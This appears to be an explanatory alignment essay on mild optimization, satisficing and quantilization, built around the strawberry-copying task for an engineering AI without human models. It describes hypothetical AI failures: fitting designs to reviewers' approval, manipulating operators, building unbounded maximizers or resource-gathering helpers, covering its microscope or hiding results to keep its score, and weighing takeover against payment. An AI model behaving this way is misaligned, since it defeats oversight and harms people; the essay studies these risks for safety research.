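# Mild optimization and quantilization for an engineering AI without models of humans

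## The strawberry task and an engineering AI without models of people

Goal-directed AI systems are usually built to maximize some measure of success. In AI safety, mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and no harder, in the hope of doing less damage where the designers described the goal badly. The strawberry task is a thought experiment that shows why this would be useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has for years posed the task of putting two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not necessarily of molecules, and doing nothing else. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) quotes a podcast interview in which he explained that the copy should look the same under an optical microscope, though perhaps not under a scanning electron microscope. The AI should also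 not destroy the world in the process.

Nate Soares (2022) explains in *A central AI alignment problem* that each part of the task tests something different. Copying a strawberry at the cellular level requires a very capable system. A commenter who sketched a route through ordinary plant biology guessed that this route would take a thousand people a hundred years. If the system copies a strawberry when asked, rather than doing some other impressive thing, its makers have shown that they can direct it. The last part, "nothing else", tests restraint. Soares thinks success there would show that the system is corrigible, meaning that it tolerates correction and shutdown, or that it has learned a delicate human notion of inaction.

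### An engineering AI that knows nothing about people

The task doesn't seem to require any knowledge of people, so one might give it to a human-blind engineering AI. Such a system is trained and used only for science and engineering, and it contains no human models. A human model here is anything in a system that predicts or imitates human preferences, approval, thought or behavior. Today's language models contain many of these because they learn from human writing.

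*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the best-known case for leaving human models out. Its first reason is that they make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers. If the AI has learned about transit but nothing about reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval, which is the only test they have. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of understanding. They want the audit to be independent of what is being audited. Some dependence remains even without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting and debugging bad designs will eventually select for designs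 that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker.

The second reason is bugs. A programming error might flip the sign of an objective, so that the system works against what its makers intended. This is probably a nuisance in a system that solves abstract puzzles, but it could be about the worst possible outcome in one whose objective encodes human preferences in detail. Manipulation is a related danger. A system with a good psychological model of its operators can infer which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react, and Kumar and Garrabrant think that a design which models people well is very close to one which manipulates them. They also worry that outsiders could extort a system that cares about human values by threatening those values, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

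Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes) to make sure that it models nothing outside that sandbox. Hubinger does not claim that the training objective itself is safe, because in the limit the best performers on such problems would probably acquire goals, such as gaining resources, that set them against people. The hope is that the sandbox keeps such goals from forming, but a model that stays within it could still build another model that does not. A STEM AI could bring enormous benefits through protein folding or nanotechnology, but it could not help align later systems with people, since its safety depends on not modeling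 people at all. It might even make matters worse by giving everyone the technology to build more dangerous AI.

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised the main objection, which is that a ban on human models gives up one of the more promising safeguards, oversight of a system's reasoning. People can grade a system's results without teaching it much about themselves, but useful oversight also grades the reasoning that led to those results, and that feedback carries a lot of information about the people who give it. Shah also doubted that the absence of human models would protect anyone from a system far above human level, which could quickly learn about people if it had a reason to. Garrabrant replied that inspectors may one day be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he had little hope that they could tell innocent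 thoughts about people from manipulative ones. He did not want to rely on systems without human models forever, and both men thought the approach unlikely to succeed.

Another drawback, more important here, is that it is unclear how to tell a system without human models what to do, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. Most instructions work because the listener fills in what they leave out. If the system cannot do this, someone has to write those details down. Engineering problems do reveal some information about the people who set them, so the system's ignorance of people is a matter of degree.

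### Drafting the specification

A complete physical specification would state, in physical terms, the wanted result, every forbidden side effect and the condition for stopping. A first draft for the strawberry task might go like this:

1. **Result.** By a set time, two strawberries lie on this plate, and every cell in one matches a cell in the other by type and, within a few micrometers, by position.
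2. **Side effects.** Everything else ends up as near as possible to the state it would have reached had the system done nothing.
3. **Stopping.** Once the first clause holds, the system does nothing more.

Most of the first clause can be specified, but the word "strawberry" leaves a gap. A model of the world in terms of atoms or fields has no entry labeled "strawberry", so the designers must find the pattern inside the model that corresponds to a real strawberry and exclude, for example, a plastic one that looks right to the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* studies a toy version of this problem. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that shifts one square diagonally every four steps. Imaginary scientists see only the readings from a couple of sensors, and the problem is to locate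 the gliders behind those readings. The strawberry gap is probably the most tractable of the three, since a system with botanical knowledge gives its designers much to work with.

The second clause is much harder to specify. A list of forbidden effects will always miss some, so *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for a general concept of "low impact" that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal were dangerous. The obvious formula penalizes the expected distance between the outcome of the system's plan π and the outcome of a plan π₀ in which it does nothing, E‖o(π) − o(π₀)‖. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the consequences of using this penalty.

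Counting affected objects fails because even a twitching thumb exerts a tiny gravitational pull on every atom its influence can ever reach. Every action therefore gets the same maximal penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect which action the system picks. Measuring how far things move is better, but any action will eventually rearrange the atmosphere, so the penalty gives the system little reason not to rearrange it to suit itself. Taken literally, the formula also rewards cancelling out good consequences. An AI that cures cancer could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to hold the death rate steady. It could also spread across the galaxy to keep everything there in its expected place.

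Designers could try to exempt whatever follows from success. In Arbital's example, an AI must paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, which should be allowed. If the paint consists of nanomachines that keep replicating, the replication also follows from painting the cars. People are fine with the first effect and would hate the second, and nobody has found a way to define that difference in terms of particles. The operators' surprise at the second strawberry is also an allowed effect, but the clause as drafted gives the system a reason to hide the strawberry from them.

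Another suggestion is to restrict what the system thinks about, for instance to a few cubic feet of space around the plate. A critic pointed out that a machine that optimizes one small volume and ignores everything outside it might well release as much waste heat as a bomb into its surroundings. The reply was that the suggestion suits only a mildly superhuman system in a sealed, remote place, with people watching for heat and poison, and that accidental waste is easier to guard against than harm a system has planned. That seems a fair answer to the objection, but the suggestion's proponent conceded that nobody yet knows how to control what a system thinks about.

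The third clause raises two problems. First, "the system" has to include whatever the system has built. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* points out that if an operator aborts the job midway, the nanomachines must switch off as well as the AI. Second, the system can never be quite certain that the first clause holds. If it acts to make success as probable as possible, it will always have another cell to check or another guard to post around the plate. Making such a system stop is a hard problem in its own right, especially in long projects.

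In 2021 someone suggested to Yudkowsky that a computer search for proofs might help produce a safe design. Yudkowsky asked how one would state the theorem that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will put the two strawberries on the plate, inventing all the technology it needs, without destroying the world. Anyone who could state it, he wrote, would have "done 250% of the work required to align an AGI". The questioner then conceded that the theorem they had in mind would ensure that the strawberries reached the plate, but almost certainly not that the world survived. A better theorem prover does not help with this, because someone must state the theorem before the prover can search for a proof.

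### Is the task a fair one?

Some critics think the draft fails because the task is ill-posed. The atoms for a second strawberry must come from somewhere, the research needs electricity, and any new technology leaves traces, so "nothing else" cannot be taken literally. Defenders answer that the phrase rules out large direct effects on the world and any deliberate steering of it. People could put the necessary materials in a room, or a football stadium if needed, and ask the system to leave everything else alone. This answer shows that the task is a meaningful challenge but does little to specify it, since "large effects on the world" just restates the second clause.

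One critic would prefer a less ambitious test, in which a robot enters a stranger's home and makes coffee. Defenders of the strawberry task object that a person could easily watch and check such a robot, or even steer it by remote control. The strawberry task is meant to represent jobs that people cannot supervise this way.

A more interesting complaint is that a well-aligned AI would fail the task. To pass, it would have to finish the strawberries and then do nothing while 1.8 people die every second, which an AI that cared about people would not do. The task may therefore be harder than anything a safe AI needs to do. Defenders reply that the limited engineering jobs they would want from a first powerful system look about as hard, for similar reasons. An engineering AI without models of people avoids part of the complaint, because it does not know that anyone is dying. But the habits of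 thought that led it to make the first copy are still likely to lead it to start another, and "stop after one" is an odd thing for a trained mind to want.

Pope makes the same point about training. Nobody could raise a child whose values revolve around duplicating one strawberry. Deep learning instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the available examples of it, and there are almost no examples of this one. Pope would train a system on broad aims, such as following instructions and not disrupting things, and then direct it through the strawberry task in many supervised steps. This is sensible engineering advice, but it brings back the human models that the human-blind design was meant to avoid.

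Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, goes further in a comment on Soares's essay, calling corrigibility ill-defined even as an informal idea and proposing that an AI should learn its user's preferences directly. Elsewhere, Kosoy has argued that "without undesirable side effects" is a very complex condition, while the goal of a given agent may have a fairly short mathematical definition. Yudkowsky thinks learning preferences is much harder, because the AI would have to extend what it learned about human wishes to options no human has ever considered, and only human raters, whom it could fool, would check the result. If Kosoy is right, teaching an AI its user's preferences is easier than building a human-blind AI. The case for human-blind systems depends on this dispute, which is unsettled.

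### Why a maximizer finds the gaps

An incomplete specification is a bigger problem for a maximizer, a system that always takes the option with the highest expected score, than for a system that treats the missing parts carelessly but without bias. A maximizer ranks its options by a proxy score, a written-down measure that leaves out some of what its users care about. An option's hidden cost is the harm it does that the score doesn't count.

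In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a simple result about such scores. In their model, users care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the score includes only some of them. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a better score. This need not be a disaster, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes one, with arbitrarily large losses if the neglected attribute can fall far enough.

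*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of the effect. A system can produce three outputs. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the third output has a lot of that feature.

| Output | How often it ordinarily appears | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
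| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a useful guide across ordinary outputs, since the first beats the second on both score and quality, and the third rarely appears. A maximizer picks the third every time and gets a quality of 0.4. Drawing outputs at random, without using the score, would give an average quality of about 0.74.

This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The example is mainly extremal, meaning that a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in current language models, where hard training pushes them toward outputs that were rare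 in the data the score was based on, and the score stops tracking quality for those outputs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that some proxies survive strong optimization, depending on the measure and the options available. But designers cannot tell beforehand which ones will. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that they would need to know how the error in the score behaves at the extremes, which they cannot know without already having the true goal in mathematical form. It concludes that there should be a limit on how hard general-purpose systems optimize.

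*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the idea some mathematical support. In its model, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true goal. Yet for any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present state of affairs. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law establishes only that such a proxy exists, so designers would still have to find it and the right degree of constraint. For the strawberry task, the question is whether optimizing less hard can make up for the draft's lack of a physical definition of harm and a stopping condition that covers everything the system has built.

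## Asking for a good-enough result instead of the best one

The simplest way to optimize less hard is to set a level that a result has to reach and accept any result that reaches it, without checking whether a better one exists. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and he called the required level an aspiration level. It is an obvious first thing to try with a human-blind engineering AI, because an aspiration level is just a number, and nobody has to show the system how people grow strawberries or what they would think of its plans. The system's behavior then depends on where that number enters the calculation.

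### A score that stops at 1

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses Simon's aspiration level as a function that equals 1 when an outcome exceeds a reference point and 0 when it doesn't. For the strawberry task, the score U would be 1 if a matching copy lies on the plate at the set time, and 0 otherwise. A second copy adds nothing to the score, so the system has no reason to cover the planet with strawberries.

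A system that maximizes this score still runs into the stopping problem. Since it can never be certain that the copy matches, it maximizes the expected score, which here is just the probability of success:

E[U] = 1 × P(copy) + 0 × P(no copy) = P(copy)

If plans are scored only by their chance of success, a plan with a 0.9999 chance beats one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always raises that chance slightly, the best plan uses all the energy the system can reach. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) mentions the same failure in an agent whose goal is only a fixed number of paperclips and which counts them over and over.

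Recent proposals for risk-averse AI also use bounded scores. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. It suggests the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) for wealth w, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01 per dollar, an AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it tries, and a 51% chance of being paid as promised if it cooperates. It would cooperate for about $394, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe.

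Risk aversion of this kind could be a useful safeguard, but it isn't mild optimization. When a reader of the Forethought proposal brought up quantilizers, which choose at random among high-scoring options, one author replied that such risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Another reader argued that AIs need diminishing returns so that they don't finish a task and then use up the world's resources making sure it's done. Diminishing returns could well have the opposite effect, because a system that values its last million dollars at almost nothing gives up almost nothing by spending it on another check.

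An AI without models of humans could not use the scheme anyway, because weighing an offer of payment requires estimating whether people will keep their word. One of the training methods depends on human models too. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. They hoped the models would draw on their broader understanding of such a character in unfamiliar situations.

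This partly worked. When the researchers changed the format of the test questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, an author was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training.

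"Risk-averse" can also mean paying special attention to the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model so that users can adjust its sensitivity to risk when they run it. This may help with bad outcomes that get low scores. But if the score leaves out some harm, a plan that causes it can score very well even in its worst cases.

### A threshold on the expected score

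Instead of asking for the highest expected score, designers could set a threshold, say 0.95, and let the system carry out any plan that reaches it. This permits mild behavior, since the system can use a modest laboratory procedure with a 0.96 chance of success and stop searching. But it equally permits a plan that turns the surrounding county into guarded strawberry laboratories and succeeds with probability 0.99999999.

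Some other part of the design has to choose between them. A commenter on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) pointed out that a fully specified satisficer consists of a function u that rates solutions, a threshold u₀, and a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ … in which it considers them. It takes the first solution for which u(x) ≥ u₀. The learning rule in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) similarly stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its aspiration level.

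This makes sense when all the actions are harmless, but it is much less reassuring when the system can invent new ones. Another commenter observed that "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" may be nearly equivalent to the system, which may then take whichever its search finds first. The strawberry score depends only on what is on the plate, so plans with the same score can have enormously different effects on the rest of the world.

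The threshold is also hard to set. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. Earlier work had proved that, under certain conditions, the learner's total expected loss stays below a finite bound. But if the threshold is too high, the learner never stops exploring. For an engineering AI, setting the threshold too high is worse. If the best modest plan has a 0.9 chance of success, every plan that passes a threshold of 0.95 is immodest. To avoid this, the designers would need to know what modest plans can achieve with technology that nobody has invented yet. Armstrong noticed that people who imagine satisficers usually look at how hard the problem is and then choose a reasonable threshold, and he wanted to automate that step too.

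The choice of score also matters. If the score counted paperclips without limit and the threshold were an expected nine, a plan with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would pass, because its expected number is ten. The 0-or-1 strawberry score rules out such gambles, so the threshold and the 0-or-1 score work better together than either does alone.

A threshold does not fully solve the stopping problem. The system is done once its expected score reaches 0.95, but later evidence could lower that estimate, and the designers may want the result to last. They could require that the expected score never fall below the threshold again. A reply in the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post pointed out that the system could then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no new information would lower the estimate. In the strawberry laboratory, the system could meet the requirement by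 covering the microscope after one good reading.

### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

One of the plans that a threshold permits is to build a maximizer and let it do the job. Armstrong argued that this is often an easy way for a self-improving satisficer to reach its goal. In general,

E[U, given an agent that maximizes U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

because the maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected score, while the satisficer sometimes makes another. There are exceptions, for instance when other agents punish maximizers. Otherwise, if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that meets its threshold, a maximizer in its place would do at least as well. Rewriting itself may be simpler than working through the strategy. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-programmed rules against this, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous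 as maximizers.

Several commenters objected that a satisficer which already meets its threshold has no reason to change. They are right, and the title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong, because the inequality makes building a maximizer acceptable but not preferable. But the system could still build a maximizer without preferring it, if its search happens to reach that option early. A maximizer may also be shorter and simpler to describe than a detailed plan for growing tissue.

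In some cases an agent can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. One commenter imagined a game show contestant, Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. To raise it to nine, she has to rewrite herself as a maximizer before the game begins, so that she will hold out for ten.

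The same could happen with the strawberries. Suppose half of all tissue cultures turn out poorly and allow at most a 0.92 chance of success, while the other half turn out well and allow 0.99. A system that settles for 0.95 whenever it can will average 0.935, which is below its threshold, while a maximizer will average 0.955. A system that chooses its whole strategy at the outset wouldn't need to rewrite itself, as another commenter noted, but it would still have to aim higher than 0.95 when the culture turns out well.

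Yudkowsky explains the weakness by distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability. A way of making decisions is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it. It is reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer can approve both of building another satisficer and of building a maximizer. A small change could turn a satisficer into a maximizer, since at many points inside a planning system, taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking an acceptable one. The system could also leave its own code unchanged and build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and the helper might continue after the strawberries are finished.

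Armstrong later tried to state what people want from a satisficer. Here S(u) is a limited satisficer that pursues a goal u, and M(v) is a maximizer of some other goal v. For many goals v, M(v) should gain little by converting S(u) to its own goal or by trading with it. The existence of S(u) should also have little effect on how well M(v) does, and reveal little about the future. S(u) should not effectively help a maximizer of u or effectively resist an agent that is trying to minimize u.

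These conditions cover things that a threshold leaves out, though they don't specify how to build a system that meets them. Such a system will not build a maximizer of its own goal, because it gives no effective help to one, and it will not fortify the laboratory against someone who wants to eat the strawberry, because it doesn't resist interference. None of this requires a model of people, but somebody has to decide which other goals to include, and leaving out everything people care about would give them little protection. One of Armstrong's more tentative suggestions is to have the system learn which variables people care about and keep them within their usual range, which a system without a model of people cannot do.

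The commenter who described the three ingredients of a satisficer proposed a more direct remedy. The system would consider solutions roughly in order of increasing n(x), where n(x) measures the effort and outside harm that solution x involves. A system that has to dim a room would then adjust the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. This is probably how most people picture a satisficer. But n has to include outside harm, which the second clause of the strawberry draft failed to define. Effort alone is a poor substitute, because the plan that takes the least effort may be to write a program that does everything else.

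### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues try to avoid maximization more thoroughly. In *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024), the system has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target, and overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. The quantity could be a number of apples or a temperature, and more of it need not be better. The system has a model that gives the probability of each result of each action. From this it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from every state, and after every action. It then proceeds as follows:

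1. For each available action, it sets a target for the total that would follow. This is the current target E if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action can achieve.
2. It picks one action whose target E⁻ is at or below E, and one whose target E⁺ is at or above E. Both can be the same action.
3. It computes p = (E − E⁻)/(E⁺ − E⁻), the probability of taking the higher action that makes the average come out at E. If the two targets are equal, any p will do.
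4. It draws one of the two actions with these probabilities, carries it out and observes the new state.
5. It notes how far up the action's feasible range the action's target was, and sets the new target equally far up the range of the new state. Then it starts again from step 1.

Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two packs. If it walks, it is sure to reach the market, so it can expect between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it gets there in time with probability 2/3, so it can expect between 2 and 4. If it stays at home, it gets none.

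The robot could walk to the market with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, and otherwise stay at home. Or it could take public transport, which gets it to the market only two times in three. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, and the average over all trips is again 2.5.

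Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that this procedure always hits the target in expectation if the target is achievable and the model is correct. The proof covers finite models in which no state recurs, and works backward from the final states. In the strawberry task, the quantity would be 1 if the copy exists at the end and 0 if not, and the designers could ask for an expected value between 0.95 and 0.97. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success would overshoot that range, so the system has no reason to push the chance of success above 0.97.

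The extreme plan is still acceptable, because the system could carry it out with probability 0.96, do nothing otherwise, and land inside the range. In an example from Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, a system that has to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could hit the target in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Any safety has to come from the choice of actions in step 2, which the proof doesn't restrict.

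*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The system first finds a set of reference policies whose expected results surround a point in the target region. At each step, it picks one action freely and several others that can correct for it, then gives the freely chosen action as much probability as the target allows.

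Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result lands in the region. They could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, but in tests on small random environments the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. The regions can also set bounds on the probabilities of events, for example at least 0.95 for the copy and at most 0.01 for a fire. This is a convenient way to forbid side effects, but it covers only those that somebody has thought of.

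For the rest, Dima and colleagues suggest general safety criteria. One of them, disordering potential, needs no model of humans. It measures how unpredictable the system could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. Formally, it is the largest Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, that any policy could give to the future sequence of states. The criterion favors a system with a pipette over one with a vat of self-replicating machines, which has a much higher disordering potential.

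The formula also counts unpredictability that comes from the environment itself. A system could therefore lower the formula's value by removing whatever makes its surroundings unpredictable, and people are a large part of that. Even a system without a model of humans might treat them as a source of noise.

Another criterion is closeness to a default policy, meaning some ordinary way of doing the job. Dima and colleagues suggest that the system could learn this default by watching humans or other agents do similar tasks. If it watches humans, it acquires a human model. Heitzig's later work relies more heavily on human models. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that protects people's long-term ability to pursue their own goals. The objective in Heitzig and Potham (2026) covers a wide variety of possible human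 goals and can account for models of bounded human rationality, so a system without models of humans could not use it.

Simple criteria can also lead to the extreme actions they are meant to prevent, because they take only the next step into account. Suppose a robot has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick at most six a day. If it prefers actions that keep its target near the middle of what is still achievable, it picks six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rests. If it prefers small daily harvests, it does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and has to pick six on each of the last two. Disordering potential takes later steps into account, but it is still a proxy. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright. Their system would choose safer-looking actions more often but still leave a good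 deal to chance.

They regard chance as a safety measure in itself, since a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Whether that is true depends on which actions are adequate. If most of the plans the system can find that reach a 0.95 chance of success involve dangerous machinery, a randomly chosen one probably will too. A threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the system takes. To leave that to chance, the designers still have to decide which plans the system can choose from and how likely each one should be.

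## Choosing at random from the best fraction of options

With a quantilizer, the designers make both of these decisions explicitly. They supply a fraction q and a base distribution γ, a probability distribution over options that they trust to be safe on average. The system ranks the options by expected proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of γ. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, introduced the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. To show what can go wrong without it, the paper describes a trading system whose score counts its winnings but not the market crash it causes. MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, *New paper*, describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing.

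In the strawberry task, an option could be a complete design for a tissue-growing procedure. Suppose for now that somebody has a suitable γ over such designs.

### How a quantilizer picks an option

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of options from γ.
2. Estimate the expected proxy score of each one.
3. Rank them and keep the top fraction q.
4. Pick one of those at random and carry it out.

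With 1,000 draws and q = 0.01, the system keeps ten designs and carries out one of them. A design that γ makes twice as likely as another turns up about twice as often among the draws, so if both are good enough to keep, the system is also twice as likely to pick it. Written as a formula, the quantilizer's own distribution Q is

Q(x) = γ(x)/q if x is in the top fraction, and Q(x) = 0 otherwise.

If an option straddles the cutoff, the system keeps only enough of that option's probability to fill the fraction. With q = 1, the system draws from γ. As q shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer over the options with nonzero probability under γ.

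Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* describe two ways to build a quantilizer today. The system can estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, then draw from γ until an option beats it, which takes about 1/q draws on average. Or it can draw N options from γ and take the best. The second method is a little less effective but has the same safety property, because an option can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under γ. If 1% of designs work and those designs score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks a working design, whereas the best of 100 draws works only 63% of the time.

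Both methods take a lot of computation when q is small. A system with q set at one in a million has to generate and score about a million designs for each one it carries out. Training a system to produce such choices directly would be more practical, but when asked about quantilizers in the discussion of risk-averse AIs, a Forethought author called training one an open problem.

### The limit on hidden costs

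Let c(x) be the hidden cost of option x, and suppose that it is never negative. The formula for Q makes no option more than 1/q times likelier than it is under γ, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)c(x) = E_γ[c]/q.

The expected hidden cost of a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing from γ, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This bound applies to a single choice and weakens when choices are repeated.

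The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is, so nobody has to list the forbidden side effects or define harm in terms of particles, which is where the second clause of the strawberry draft failed. The designers only need to know that designs drawn from γ do little harm on average, which is much easier than knowing which designs are harmful. This is the main reason quantilizing looks promising for an AI without models of people.

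Suppose γ contains 1,000 equally likely designs. One of them does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the others do none, so a random design does 1 unit of harm on average. If the bad design has the highest proxy score, a maximizer picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten designs with the highest proxy scores. At most one of these is the bad one, so the average harm is at most 1,000/10 = 100 units. In the worst case, the quantilizer still has a one-in-ten chance of doing the full 1,000 units of harm.

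Choosing at random protects a quantilizer when harmful options tend to be the ones that the score ranks highest, as they often are when a system exploits a gap in its score. If the bad design were equally likely to have any rank, a maximizer and a quantilizer would each pick it one time in a thousand and lose 1 on average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes this point with an analogy to the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is fast on typical lists and slow on a few unlucky ones. Shuffling the list first is a good precaution if somebody might supply an unlucky list on purpose.

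One reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked why the system should randomize instead of always taking the option at the 95th percentile. The bad design may be at exactly that rank, and then the system incurs the hidden cost of 1,000 every time. Another reader suggested drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile, to avoid the extreme top. That band is as wide as the top 10%, so the bound on hidden costs is the same, but the expected score is lower. Using that band would help only if the designers had another reason to think the harmful options are at the very top.

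The limit also applies to building maximizers, which satisficers tend to do. If the probability of building a maximizer is one in a million under γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one with probability at most one in ten thousand, however well the maximizer would score. A threshold on the expected score doesn't limit this probability.

### Why nothing else does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy of its kind. Let U be the expected proxy score and let P be any other way of choosing among the options. If

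E_P[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q for every cost function c ≥ 0,

then E_P[U] ≤ E_Q[U]. In words, if designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average under γ, and they want to be sure that it grows by no more than a factor of 1/q, then no strategy gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

The first step of the proof is to show that any P that meets the guarantee must satisfy P(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every option x. Suppose instead that P makes some option x* more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. If x* has cost 1/γ(x*) and every other option has cost 0, the expected cost is 1 under γ but P(x*)/γ(x*) under P, which is more than 1/q, so the guarantee fails for this cost function. The second step is to show that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps, because it gives the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability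 runs out.

The theorem explains why some other ways of staying close to γ are less safe. For example, a system might add a bonus to the proxy score of options that are typical of γ, then take the option with the highest total. Because it always picks a single option, all the hidden loss could be in that option. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that there is no limit to how large this loss could be when the options form a continuous range and each has zero probability under γ.

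Developers of language models often use a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to produce its outputs than the original model was. The penalty restricts only this average, so a few options can still become far more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a KL divergence of about 0.69 from γ and can at most double the hidden cost. A system that follows γ 99% of the time and otherwise picks one option that γ would produce once in 10³⁰ draws has a lower divergence, about 0.63, but makes that option 10²⁸ times more likely. The KL penalty has its own optimality theorem, as one commenter noted, but under a different assumption about the cost.

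### The price of a hard task

The same cap that limits harm also limits success. Let p be the probability that an option drawn from γ succeeds at the task. No successful option becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. If the designers want it to succeed with probability s, they need

s ≤ p/q, and therefore q ≤ p/s.

The bound on the expected hidden cost, E_γ[c]/q, is then at least s/p times the average cost under γ.

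When a task is easy, the hidden cost can grow only a little. If half of the designs in γ work and the designers want a 95% chance of success, they can set q at about 0.53, and the hidden cost can at most roughly double. If one design in a hundred works, the hidden cost may grow by a factor of up to 95. The strawberry task requires technology that doesn't exist yet, so almost every design in a cautious γ will fail. If one in a million works, q can be no larger than about 0.00000105, and the hidden cost may grow by a factor of up to 950,000.

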